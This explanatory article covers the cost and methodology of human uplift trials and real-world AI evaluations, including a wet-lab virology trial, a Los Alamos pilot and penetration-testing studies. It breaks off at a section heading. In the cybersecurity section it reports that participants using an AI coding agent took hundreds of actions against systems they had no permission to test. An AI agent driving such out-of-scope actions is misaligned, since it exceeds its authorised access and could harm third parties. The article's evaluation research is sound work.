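# Why real-world and human-involving experiments are slow and costly for evaluating AI systems

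## What these experiments measure and why software tests are cheaper

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or can help a person do. Developers, governments and outside researchers use these evaluations to judge whether a system is useful and whether it is safe to release. Most capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A program sends each task to the AI system, collects the answer and scores it. A programming benchmark might contain several hundred bugs from real software projects, each with checks that pass only when the bug is fixed.

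Benchmarks cannot settle some questions, such as whether access to AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet an eight-week trial that summer, which observed novices working in a laboratory, found no significant effect of AI access on whether they completed the core tasks, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

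### Three kinds of experiment

Most experiments on people working with an AI system are human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without access to the system. For example, forty law students might draft the same contract, with a coin toss deciding which of them may use a chatbot. This is a randomized controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides which people or tasks get the treatment. The group with the AI system is called the treatment arm, and the group without it is called the control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, even though AI access may leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

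Other experiments let an AI system act on physical things or live systems. For example, a household robot runs a program that an AI system wrote and tries to put a moka pot on a stove, and someone checks whether the pot ends up upright on the burner. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example throughout its survey of AI-written programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. An AI system that handles a shop's real orders raises similar problems, because its mistakes affect customers.

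An evaluator may also want to compare an AI system with human workers. People and the AI system then do the same tasks separately, and the people's measured performance is the human baseline. Both sides should have the same instructions, answer format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) specifies. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological skills that matter for biosecurity, researchers hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. Each AI model ran every task ten times.

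Human baselines can require a lot of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours in total, or well over a year of full-time work for one person. People may also need time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at designing experiments, paid 24 experienced researchers for 4 to 16 hours of background reading each before showing them the task.

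### Four properties that make a software test cheap

An evaluator can copy a software test, reset it exactly, run it in parallel and score it automatically. All four are harder when a test involves people or physical materials, though not equally so.

Software tests are easier to repeat exactly than experiments with people or physical equipment. Every AI system that takes a benchmark, now or next year, can receive identical tasks. Human participants differ from one another, and anyone who repeats a task has experience from the first attempt. Physical trials vary too. Li and colleagues point to differences in starting conditions, in how surfaces touch, and in noise from sensors and motors, so one success shows only that the program worked once. Software tests can also be hard to repeat, because some companies change the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone, as Kapoor, Stroebl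 and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by keeping a fixed version of the model and the tasks.

Resetting means returning a person, object or system to its starting condition before the next trial. Version control, the software that keeps earlier states of a program, can restore the program but not an outside database or a robot's kitchen. In the kitchen, a person or extra machinery has to put objects such as a moka pot back. Human participants can't be fully reset because nobody can make them forget what they learned in the last trial.

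A benchmark for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take many steps with tools such as a web browser, could take weeks if the tasks ran one after another. Kapoor and colleagues ran the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours. People can work in parallel too, but each extra person needs pay, space and supervision for the whole task, and people who work side by side talk to each other. A second robot arm costs about as much as the first. Running in parallel also doesn't shorten the task itself, so an eight-week trial lasts eight weeks whether it has ten participants or a thousand.

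Automatic scoring is perhaps the easiest property to take for granted. Software projects often come with tests, so a program can check a repair at once. Instructions to a robot seldom specify how far a drawer must open to count as open, and once someone has decided, a person or a machine still has to check whether it happened. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of thirteen automatic detectors that judged from images whether a robot had succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Studies of people have a similar problem when the outcome is something like trust or mental effort. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the established measures need surveys, trained observers or sessions in which people think aloud.

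Software tests can score results incorrectly. Li and colleagues describe an audit that found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks of simulated robots, including a checker that counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. An advantage of benchmarks is that their owners can fix a faulty checker and rerun all the tests.

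### A simple cost model

A single formula captures most of the difference in money:

total = F + M × n × c

F is the fixed cost of designing the evaluation, M is the number of AI systems it covers, n is the number of trials per system, and c is the cost of one trial. Kapoor and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs and about $40,000 in computing costs. So M is 9, n is about 2,400, and c is about $1.84. The $40,000 doesn't include the engineering work that made the runs possible, which is part of F.

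The following example uses invented, round numbers. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and each AI system attempts each task five times. The human study needs 110 people per AI system, counting both arms, and each person costs $2,500 for a week's pay, supervision and materials.

| | Benchmark | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Trials per system, n | 500 | 110 |
| Cost of a trial, c | $2 | $2,500 |
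| Total for one system | $201,000 | $575,000 |
| Total for ten systems | $210,000 | $3,050,000 |
| Each further system | $1,000 | $275,000 |

For one AI system the human study costs less than three times as much as the benchmark. For ten it costs more than fourteen times as much, and each system after that costs 275 times as much. (Several systems tested at the same moment could share one control arm, which would narrow the gap somewhat.)

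Separating the cost of building a test from the cost of reusing it helps clarify a disagreement about how much cheaper benchmarks are than human studies. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a post from an organisation that works on biological threats, estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a human uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. METR's figures are much closer together. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and two leading biology benchmarks, VCT and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR adds that most of the trial's costs were fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there.

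METR's figures show that building a good benchmark can cost as much as a trial. But its remark about adding a model applies only while the trial is still running. If a company releases a new system three months after the trial ends, the evaluators must recruit again, while the owner of a benchmark pays only for another run. METR's better argument is that AI systems now beat most benchmarks within months, which leaves few systems to spread the fixed cost over. SecureBio thinks a benchmark typically lasts a few generations of models, and the size of the saving depends a good deal on which of them is right.

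c can also be large for software and small for people. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for running one agent on one benchmark that range from 12 cents to about $9,500, the highest being for a benchmark that requires the agent to reproduce twenty research papers. More typical costs fall in between. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in fees for one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives several hundred dollars for a single pass over a widely used coding benchmark, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a longer one. Agents do not succeed consistently, so a careful evaluator repeats the runs. Hugging Face calculates that eight repetitions would raise the cost of the $40,000 exercise to about $320,000.

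Hiring people can be cheap when the task is short and needs no special skill. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $9,000 to $11,250 to pay 750 people for an hour each online, about the price of that one pass over the twenty research papers. Long tasks, scarce expertise, and equipment or supervision for every participant make c large.

The formula also leaves out time, which may be the harder constraint. Setting up and running the laboratory trial took four people more than a year. Kulveit and colleagues want far more testing of people and AI systems together, but they concede that ethics approval, recruitment, coordination and measurement make such testing far slower than running a benchmark. They would use benchmarks for basic screening, use stand-ins for human users while a design is still changing, and keep real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

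### What practitioners report

Researchers pay for experiments with people or robots to gain validity, which is how well a result supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Construct validity is how well the tasks and scores capture the ability in question. Internal validity is how well the study shows that the treatment, and not something else, caused the difference between the study arms. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, settings and AI systems.

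*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses these three headings to group nine challenges that practitioners had met in running human uplift studies. The team, led from the American research institution RAND, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, 15 of them randomized controlled trials. Six studies dealt with biology or biological risk, and the rest covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

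| Challenge | What goes wrong | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The study covers only some of the routes to an outcome | Construct |
| Control conditions | AI is already part of everyday tools, so "without AI" has no settled meaning | Construct |
| Recruitment | The people of interest are expensive or, like real attackers, unavailable | External |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in their skill with AI, and that skill keeps changing | Internal, external |
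| Intervention fidelity | The AI system changes during the study | Construct, internal |
| Interference | Participants share what they learn, or the control arm uses AI anyway | Internal |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations affect their work | Internal, external |
| Documentation | Commercial secrecy and security keep details of the method out of print | External |
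| Interpretation | Readers apply a result for one system at one time to later systems | External |

Most of these problems would be familiar to anyone who runs trials in medicine or economics. Paskov and colleagues rated only one, intervention fidelity, as specific to language models. One interviewee saw a model start refusing far more requests under the same name while the team was still preparing its study, whereas a drug's composition doesn't change partway through a trial.

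Several of the nine directly concern cost. One interviewee wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much, which lowers c but somewhat weakens external validity. If a reviewer wants the experiment repeated with a different model, the team would have to find new participants. As another interviewee put it, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." Longer and more realistic studies also give the AI system more time to change and participants more chances to share what they know, so spending more on realism can weaken internal validity.

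Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, found through published studies and referrals, and 16 agreed to talk. Fourteen of the 16 worked for institutions in the United States and only one for an AI company, although AI companies run such studies themselves and often publish little about their methods. The median of 110 therefore describes these 16 studies and may differ considerably from the median for the whole field. The team also excluded human baselines and studied only people's use of language models, so its list applies to robots and to comparisons with human workers only by analogy.

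## One laboratory trial from planning to result

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the eight-week laboratory trial whose cost METR put at $1.9 million. The trial tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do the practical work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's methods and results. It is by far the largest trial of its kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies, including two other trials in a working laboratory, which had 8 and 10 participants.

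### Before the first session

The plan and every later change to it needed approval from an institutional review board, which protects research participants, and a biosafety committee, which judges biological risks. The team also answered to an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the ethics of publishing the results before authorising publication. To keep the work safe, the team used low-risk materials and split the work into unconnected tasks, so no participant carried out the whole procedure.

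The trial had five tasks. Participants began by handling very small volumes of liquid accurately. They then tried to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Before the trial began, the team publicly registered the main outcome as the share of participants who completed all three.

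The team advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants had to be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, which suits students on their summer break, and 81% of those who joined were undergraduates. The team aimed for 160 people and enrolled 153.

All participants took safety training, online and in person, and a four-hour course on using AI. The team randomly assigned them to arms after the course, so the 76 people who would spend the summer without AI took it too, which used about 300 hours of their time in total. Because both arms had taken the course, the team could attribute any difference between them to AI access rather than to the course.

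An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The random numbers came from a public source run by a US standards agency, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the draw. The statistician made separate draws for the morning and afternoon sessions because the arms worked in separate rooms and each room needed enough benches.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

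The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions for each participant. Because one group came in the morning and another in the afternoon, the team had to staff the laboratory for 312 hours. Trained safety officers watched throughout, according to Active Site. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a much smaller pilot, describes direct observation as unavoidable in any such study, for both data collection and safety.

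Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment was for, and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave no technical help. Participants could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, though some tasks required passing an earlier one first.

The control arm could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. The AI arm could use these and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked on laptops and phones the team supplied. For the control arm the team blocked AI sites and the AI summaries in search results, and it blocked email and messaging apps so nobody could ask a biologist for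 help.

Firewalls couldn't block AI use at home in the evenings. The rules prohibited studying for the tasks outside sessions, but in Hong and colleagues' exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used AI for help. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Self-reports probably miss some rule-breaking, but it would have taken a good deal of hidden AI use to conceal a large effect.

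Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people scoring their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a code. Two coordinators, who took no part in scoring or analysis, collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms together before passing them on.

The team had to change some of its rules during and after the trial. So few people passed the liquid-handling task at first that the team introduced a lower standard for moving on on the second day, and from day ten it let everyone move on whether or not they had met it. After the trial, the team cut the threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. It based the new threshold on what its own staff could achieve, and set it before learning which results belonged to which arm, so it couldn't choose a threshold to suit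 the results. But this change couldn't make up for the days participants had lost while stuck on the first task.

Attendance was high for such a long commitment. Of the 153 participants, 128 met the threshold of 35 sessions, and a session counted only if the participant stayed for at least 90% of it. Hourly pay and a completion bonus presumably helped. The main analysis still covered all 153, because people who give up with AI access may differ from people who give up without it, and leaving them out could create a difference between the arms that AI didn't cause.

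### Results

Nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without.

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Handling small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
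| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI arm if AI access made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

The result for the core sequence is very uncertain. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change it, and two more successes in the AI arm would have put that arm ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for far more people to finish, so 153 participants were too few.

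Cell culture, or growing cells, gave the best evidence that AI helped. Participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who met the attendance threshold, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, and P fell to 0.025, though I would not rely on that figure alone.

 

That group excludes people who dropped out, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. The team also tested only for a benefit from AI. Testing for harm as well would roughly double both P values.

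Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome registered in advance. However, it is consistent with the AI arm being ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Together, these results make a large benefit unlikely and a modest one fairly plausible.

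Surveying experts would have been much cheaper than running the trial, but it would have given the wrong answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

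Explaining the result took longer than getting it. In November 2026, more than a year after the last session, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis based on the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to show that novices lacked manual skill.

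But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), though the 29 may also have been the more able participants, so 41% is probably too high for the rest. The AI systems had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit. After seeing the 2025 results, however, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Another trial would show who is right, but it would be expensive.

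### The budget

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote METR's account of its cost. The $1.9 million comes to about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. Each participant was scheduled for 156 hours, or 23,868 hours in total, so the trial cost about $80 per scheduled hour.

These averages are useful for comparing studies, but they poorly predict the cost of a larger or smaller trial because most of the costs were fixed. Designing the tasks, getting approval and writing the analysis take about as much work for 50 participants as for 150.

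Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 153 participants added $4,000 to the bill, with $3,120 going to pay at $20 an hour and the rest to materials. Participants would then account for $612,000, and the other $1,288,000 would be fixed costs.

| Participants | Cost predicted from the average | Cost with the invented split | Cost per participant with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | $0.9 million | $1.6 million | $20,900 |
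| 153 | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $12,400 |
| 306 | $3.8 million | $2.5 million | $8,200 |

Halving the trial would have saved much less than half the money. Doubling it would have cost much less than twice as much, but only if the laboratory had room for the extra participants. With two sessions a day, it already had to hold about 75 people at a time. Another 153 people would have required an evening session, a second laboratory or a second summer, which would have raised some of the "fixed" costs.

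### Is money or staff the main limit?

Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials like this is a shortage of talent, above all people who are good at running operations, and that cost matters less than people assume. He points out that the trial cost less than one of the two biology benchmarks mentioned earlier, though a benchmark can be reused.

Much of what happened in the laboratory supports him. Staff had to pilot the tasks, get the plan through two committees, recruit 153 people, keep the scorers blind and notice on the second day that the first task was too hard. Few people have done this before. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), another version of the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, reports that when the interviewers asked practitioners to suggest others, the names were often already on their list. The work also continues after the participants go home. Righetti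 asks how a team is supposed to search hundreds of pages of chats for places where an AI system gave wrong advice. For the DNA task, that took a second group of researchers.

But Righetti's evidence has a selection effect, because he is describing a trial that found funding, and teams that never found any have no trial to write about. His post also encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, which calls for "sustained commitment and resources" in its own account of the trial and invites funders to get in touch. Staff and money aren't really separate either, since the trial's team of four would cost $600,000 a year at an assumed salary of $150,000 each. Righetti can fairly claim that a funder who offered $1.9 million tomorrow might struggle to find four people able to spend it well. His case would be stronger with a list of trials that had money but nobody to run them, which he doesn't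 give.

The answer also depends on who the participants are. Novices are cheap, but if the same trial recruited experienced biologists at an assumed $100 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $2.4 million, more than the entire original budget. Righetti wants trials with teams of experts and expects them to be substantially harder to run. The interviewee who replaced lawyers with law students had also been limited by the cost of experts, which a better operations team would not have reduced.

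Righetti is probably right, then, that staff would limit another trial with novices more than money would. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, which would cost $3.8 million a year at the 2025 price. Several AI companies could share that cost, as he suggests. But if each trial occupies four people for a year, two trials a year need eight people, and somebody has to train the second four. He expects preparation to get faster now that a team has done it once. For trials with experts, money would also be a serious limit.

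### Adding another model

Righetti's remark that another AI model is easy to add applies to a trial that is still running. It doesn't contradict the warning from one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees that a new model needs new participants, because that interviewee was talking about a trial that had ended.

Adding a model to the AI arm during a trial costs almost nothing, and Hong and colleagues did so twice. But participants moved freely between models, so the results reflect the models' combined effect and can't show what any one contributed. To measure a new model separately, the team would have needed a third arm from the start. That arm could share the existing control arm, but at the planned size of about 75 people per arm, it would still add $300,000 under the invented split above and require more bench space.

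To repeat the trial, the team would need to recruit both arms again. The old control arm is a poor comparison for new participants because people's familiarity with AI and the ordinary tools they use change within months. The two arms would need about 150 people and cost $600,000 on the same assumptions, excluding laboratory rent and supervisors' pay. The team could reuse the tasks, scoring rules and analysis code.

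METR mentions that a continuous trial, which recruits new participants as companies release new models, could get around this when decision-makers need constant evidence. The laboratory and staff would stay in place, so the trial would not end before a new model came out. Somebody would have to pay for both even in months when there was no new model to test.

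## Building a test situation that stands in for the real one

Active Site wanted to learn about dangerous viruses, but its participants made a harmless one. This was a proxy task, a safe or affordable task that stands in for the one the evaluator cares about. Adding participants won't fix a poor proxy, because the study will only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

Evaluators often have to use a stand-in for the real task. The real task may be dangerous, like growing a pathogen, or illegal, like breaking into a hospital's computers. It may be rare, and evaluators can't wait for enough real attacks to compare the attackers who used AI with those who didn't. It may also take too long. By the end of a three-year research project, the AI system the researchers started with would be several generations old.

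### From a concern to a task

The claim that AI might help someone make a biological weapon is too vague to test. The evaluator first has to decide who that person is, what equipment and money they have, and what they want to achieve, a description security researchers call a threat model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, shows how the threat model shapes the test. For an untrained person working alone, success might mean finishing a procedure with limited, second-rate materials. For someone who needs a certain quantity of a toxin, the evaluator would measure how much of a non-toxic substitute the participant made.

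The evaluator next chooses which route to a harmful goal to test. A person can usually pursue such a goal in several ways, and an evaluator seldom has the time or money to test more than one. Hong and colleagues at Active Site chose building a virus from its genetic sequence, and tested only part of that route. They left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified the DNA work.

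Then the evaluator replaces the hazardous parts. Active Site used adeno-associated virus, which cannot replicate on its own. According to its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, this virus is also generally simpler to build than influenza, so a novice who can make it may still be unable to make influenza. Checking that a substitute is safe takes some care, because beginners make mistakes. The Los Alamos team warns that harmless materials aren't safe enough if a confused participant could combine them into something hazardous.

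Researchers need a measurement and a threshold to define success. In the cell-growing task, participants had to keep cells going through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers, with at least 85% of the cells alive in each of the last two. Hong and colleagues also set an easier milestone of one round with more than 70% alive, which gave some information about participants who fell short. Intermediate measures can be misleading if the scoring is loose, as it was for the choice of materials in the DNA task.

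Finally, a few volunteers try the task in a pilot. Pilots are good at exposing a missing instruction or a faulty instrument, but a small one can't reliably predict how many people will succeed. If three of five volunteers pass, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Based on their pilots and expert advice, Hong and colleagues expected the DNA and virus tasks to be easier than they were, and cell culture to be harder. They suggest larger pilots, which would add to the cost before the trial starts.

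One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested having AI agents attempt a task before people do, to find loopholes and unclear instructions cheaply. That would work for the parts done on a computer, but it wouldn't reveal physical problems, such as beginners repeatedly spilling the sample. Others wanted organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to pay to design its own.

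### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos team recruited ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. The team randomly selected five who could use the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five could use only the internet. Everyone worked separately, with an observer present.

The three-day task was to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Participants put a ring of DNA into the bacteria on day one, grew the altered bacteria and switched on production on day two, and collected the cells on day three. A laboratory instrument then checked the cells for proinsulin. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

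| | With AI (5 people) | Without AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 5 | 4 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished all three days, first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Instrument found proinsulin | 3 | 2 |

Even if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least as large as three to one in about one pilot in four. After the second attempts the lead was four to three, and chance would produce a lead at least that large half the time. The team had defined success as finding proinsulin, but one person in each group completed all the steps without producing a detectable amount (last row). By the team's definition, the AI group's lead was three to two.

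The team concluded that the results were consistent with a benefit from AI, but that measuring it would take a study with more people. It considered direct observation at least as valuable as statistical tests. For example, the team had first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, which volunteers found distracting and which kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the equipment problem, although some people then complained that its long answers slowed them down. Discovering such problems with a handful of volunteers costs much less than discovering them in the second week of a trial with 150.

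Help from staff makes the results harder to interpret. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the team watch people work on as much of the procedure as possible, but a novice working alone has no expert to ask. If the control group got stuck more often, it probably got more help, which would have hidden some of the benefit of AI.

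### Five criteria that pull against each other

The team came away with five criteria for a good task, in order of importance:

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe | Neither the materials nor any likely mistake can hurt anyone |
| Resolving | Few or no people in the control arm can finish, which leaves room for AI to make a difference |
| Representative | The person in the threat model would plausibly use this procedure and this equipment |
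| Segmented | People who fail one part can still attempt the next |
| Objective | The score comes from a measurement and depends little on an observer's judgement |

The pilot's task fell short on two of them. It was not resolving enough, since three of the five people in the control group finished, although the team cautions that its help makes this figure unreliable. It was also not fully segmented. Only four of the ten people reached day three on their first attempt and three more on their second, so the team learned nothing about how the remaining three would have handled that day.

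Segmenting a task makes it less representative. To let everyone attempt day three, the staff would have to give people who failed day two a working culture of bacteria, but a real attacker would have to continue with the results of earlier mistakes. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and 60% of people succeed at each step when they start it with good materials. If the steps are independent, only about 8% will get through all five. An evaluator who reports only the 60% will badly overestimate what novices can do. Active Site's trial was partly segmented. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task, but the team supplied the DNA for that task, so participants didn't have to rely on DNA they had assembled themselves.

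Resolution and representativeness are also hard to combine. The Los Alamos team thinks finding a task with both would require "an immense investment" in trying out candidates on volunteers. It recommends starting with a task that fits the threat model and then adding obstacles, such as a time limit, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples. This takes less work, but the choice of obstacle can determine the result. If a chatbot were excellent at working out that a label is wrong but not much use for anything else, the trial would show a large benefit that would rarely matter to an attacker who labels his own samples. A time limit is probably the best of the three, because real projects run short of time too and a shorter trial costs less.

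Putting safety first also limits how well a test can meet the other criteria. Active Site's trial used a harmless virus, which made it safer but less representative, because influenza is harder to build.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A task can hide a real benefit if it is so easy that nearly everyone passes (a ceiling effect) or so hard that nearly everyone fails (a floor effect).

In an invented example, five people without AI have skill levels of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Another five start at the same levels, and AI raises each by 20 points, to 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The pass mark changes, but the benefit is always 20 points.

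| Pass mark | Pass without AI | Pass with AI | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | No effect (ceiling) |
| 55 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | A large effect |
| 75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A large effect |
| 95 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | No effect (floor) |

The Los Alamos rule that almost nobody in the control arm should finish protects against a ceiling. A pass mark of 75 satisfies this rule, but so does one of 95, which makes the study useless. An evaluator who pilots the task only on people without AI can't distinguish the two marks, because nobody passes at either one, so the pilot also needs to include some people with AI.

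Only nine of 153 people completed Active Site's core sequence. Active Site reports that it could detect differences better on single tasks and steps, where success rates were closer to half, though these are less direct evidence about the whole procedure. Advisers had expected novices to find cell culture difficult, but 55% of the control arm managed it, which made it one of the more informative tasks. An evaluator can rely less on luck in choosing the right difficulty by including stages that range from easy to hard and recording how far each person gets.

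### A realistic network or a controlled one

Cybersecurity researchers face the same choice between realism and control. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. An evaluator can watch testers work on a network built for the purpose or on one in everyday use.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own test network for *Beyond Automation*. They paired 40 people by similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours and an identical, isolated copy of the network. All 40 broke into its outer part, a ceiling effect that would have hidden any difference in how far people got if the study had stopped there. But 13 of the 20 people with AI (65%) also reached the network's internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 without it (15%).

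Isolation also made it safe to observe people breaking the rules. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI took at least one action against a system they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The AI group took 505 such actions in total. On a live network, some of these actions could have affected computers belonging to people outside the study.

However, the result depends on one artificial network. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal systems, 12 got in through the same weak point. If Yu and colleagues had left out that weak point, the 65% figure might have been far lower. A practitioner running another cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

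Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) prioritized realism in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They used a university's live network of about 8,000 machines to compare several AI agents with a human baseline of ten professionals. Because the agents worked alone, the study didn't measure how much AI helps people. Scores reflected how serious the discovered weaknesses were and how much skill it took to find and exploit them. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals.

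Two agents that performed about equally on a simpler test scored very differently on the live network. On a benchmark of security puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and a simpler agent solved 45.9%, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5 model. On the live network, with the same model, they scored 53.2 and 19.4 points. These scores come from single runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

This realism required a lot of supervision, because even scanning a large network can disrupt services that people rely on. One researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, so having both people watch them one after the other would have taken 64 hours of staff time. The researchers also worked with the IT staff to repair the weaknesses that the testers found, so a later study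 couldn't use the network in the same condition. The test was still a proxy, because its rules prohibited destructive actions and real attackers aren't bound by those rules.

An isolated network is better for measuring what AI access adds, because every participant can have an identical copy. A live test is more useful afterwards, to check whether the result holds in an environment the researchers didn't design.

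### One route out of many

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned against concluding that the danger is small when a trial finds no benefit from AI, because finding no benefit on one route doesn't rule out a benefit on routes that nobody studied.

Suppose there are five routes to some harmful goal, and AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 20% on one of them and does nothing for the other four. An evaluator who picks one route at random will miss the dangerous one four times out of five. Attackers can look for the route where AI helps most, and switch if the first one fails. Evaluators tend to pick routes they can test safely, quickly and with a clear score, and there is no reason to expect AI to help most on those. A positive result is easier to act on than a negative one, because one dangerous route is enough to justify concern.

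In METR's account of the Active Site trial, Righetti accepts that the trial directly tested only one threat model. He still thinks it offers useful insights about many others, partly because AI systems that score well on benchmarks in one field tend to score well in others. This is reasonable for routes that need similar skills, but less convincing when the main obstacle differs. Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the disappointing result to AI systems' mistakes in choosing DNA fragments, so the same systems might have helped considerably more on a route without that step.

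Evaluators can't test everything, and Paskov and colleagues consider a narrow study defensible if evaluators state clearly what they left out and the study matches the question it is supposed to answer. A shared task library could spread studies across more routes, but it could also concentrate them on fewer if every team picks the same convenient tasks.

### Novices or experts?

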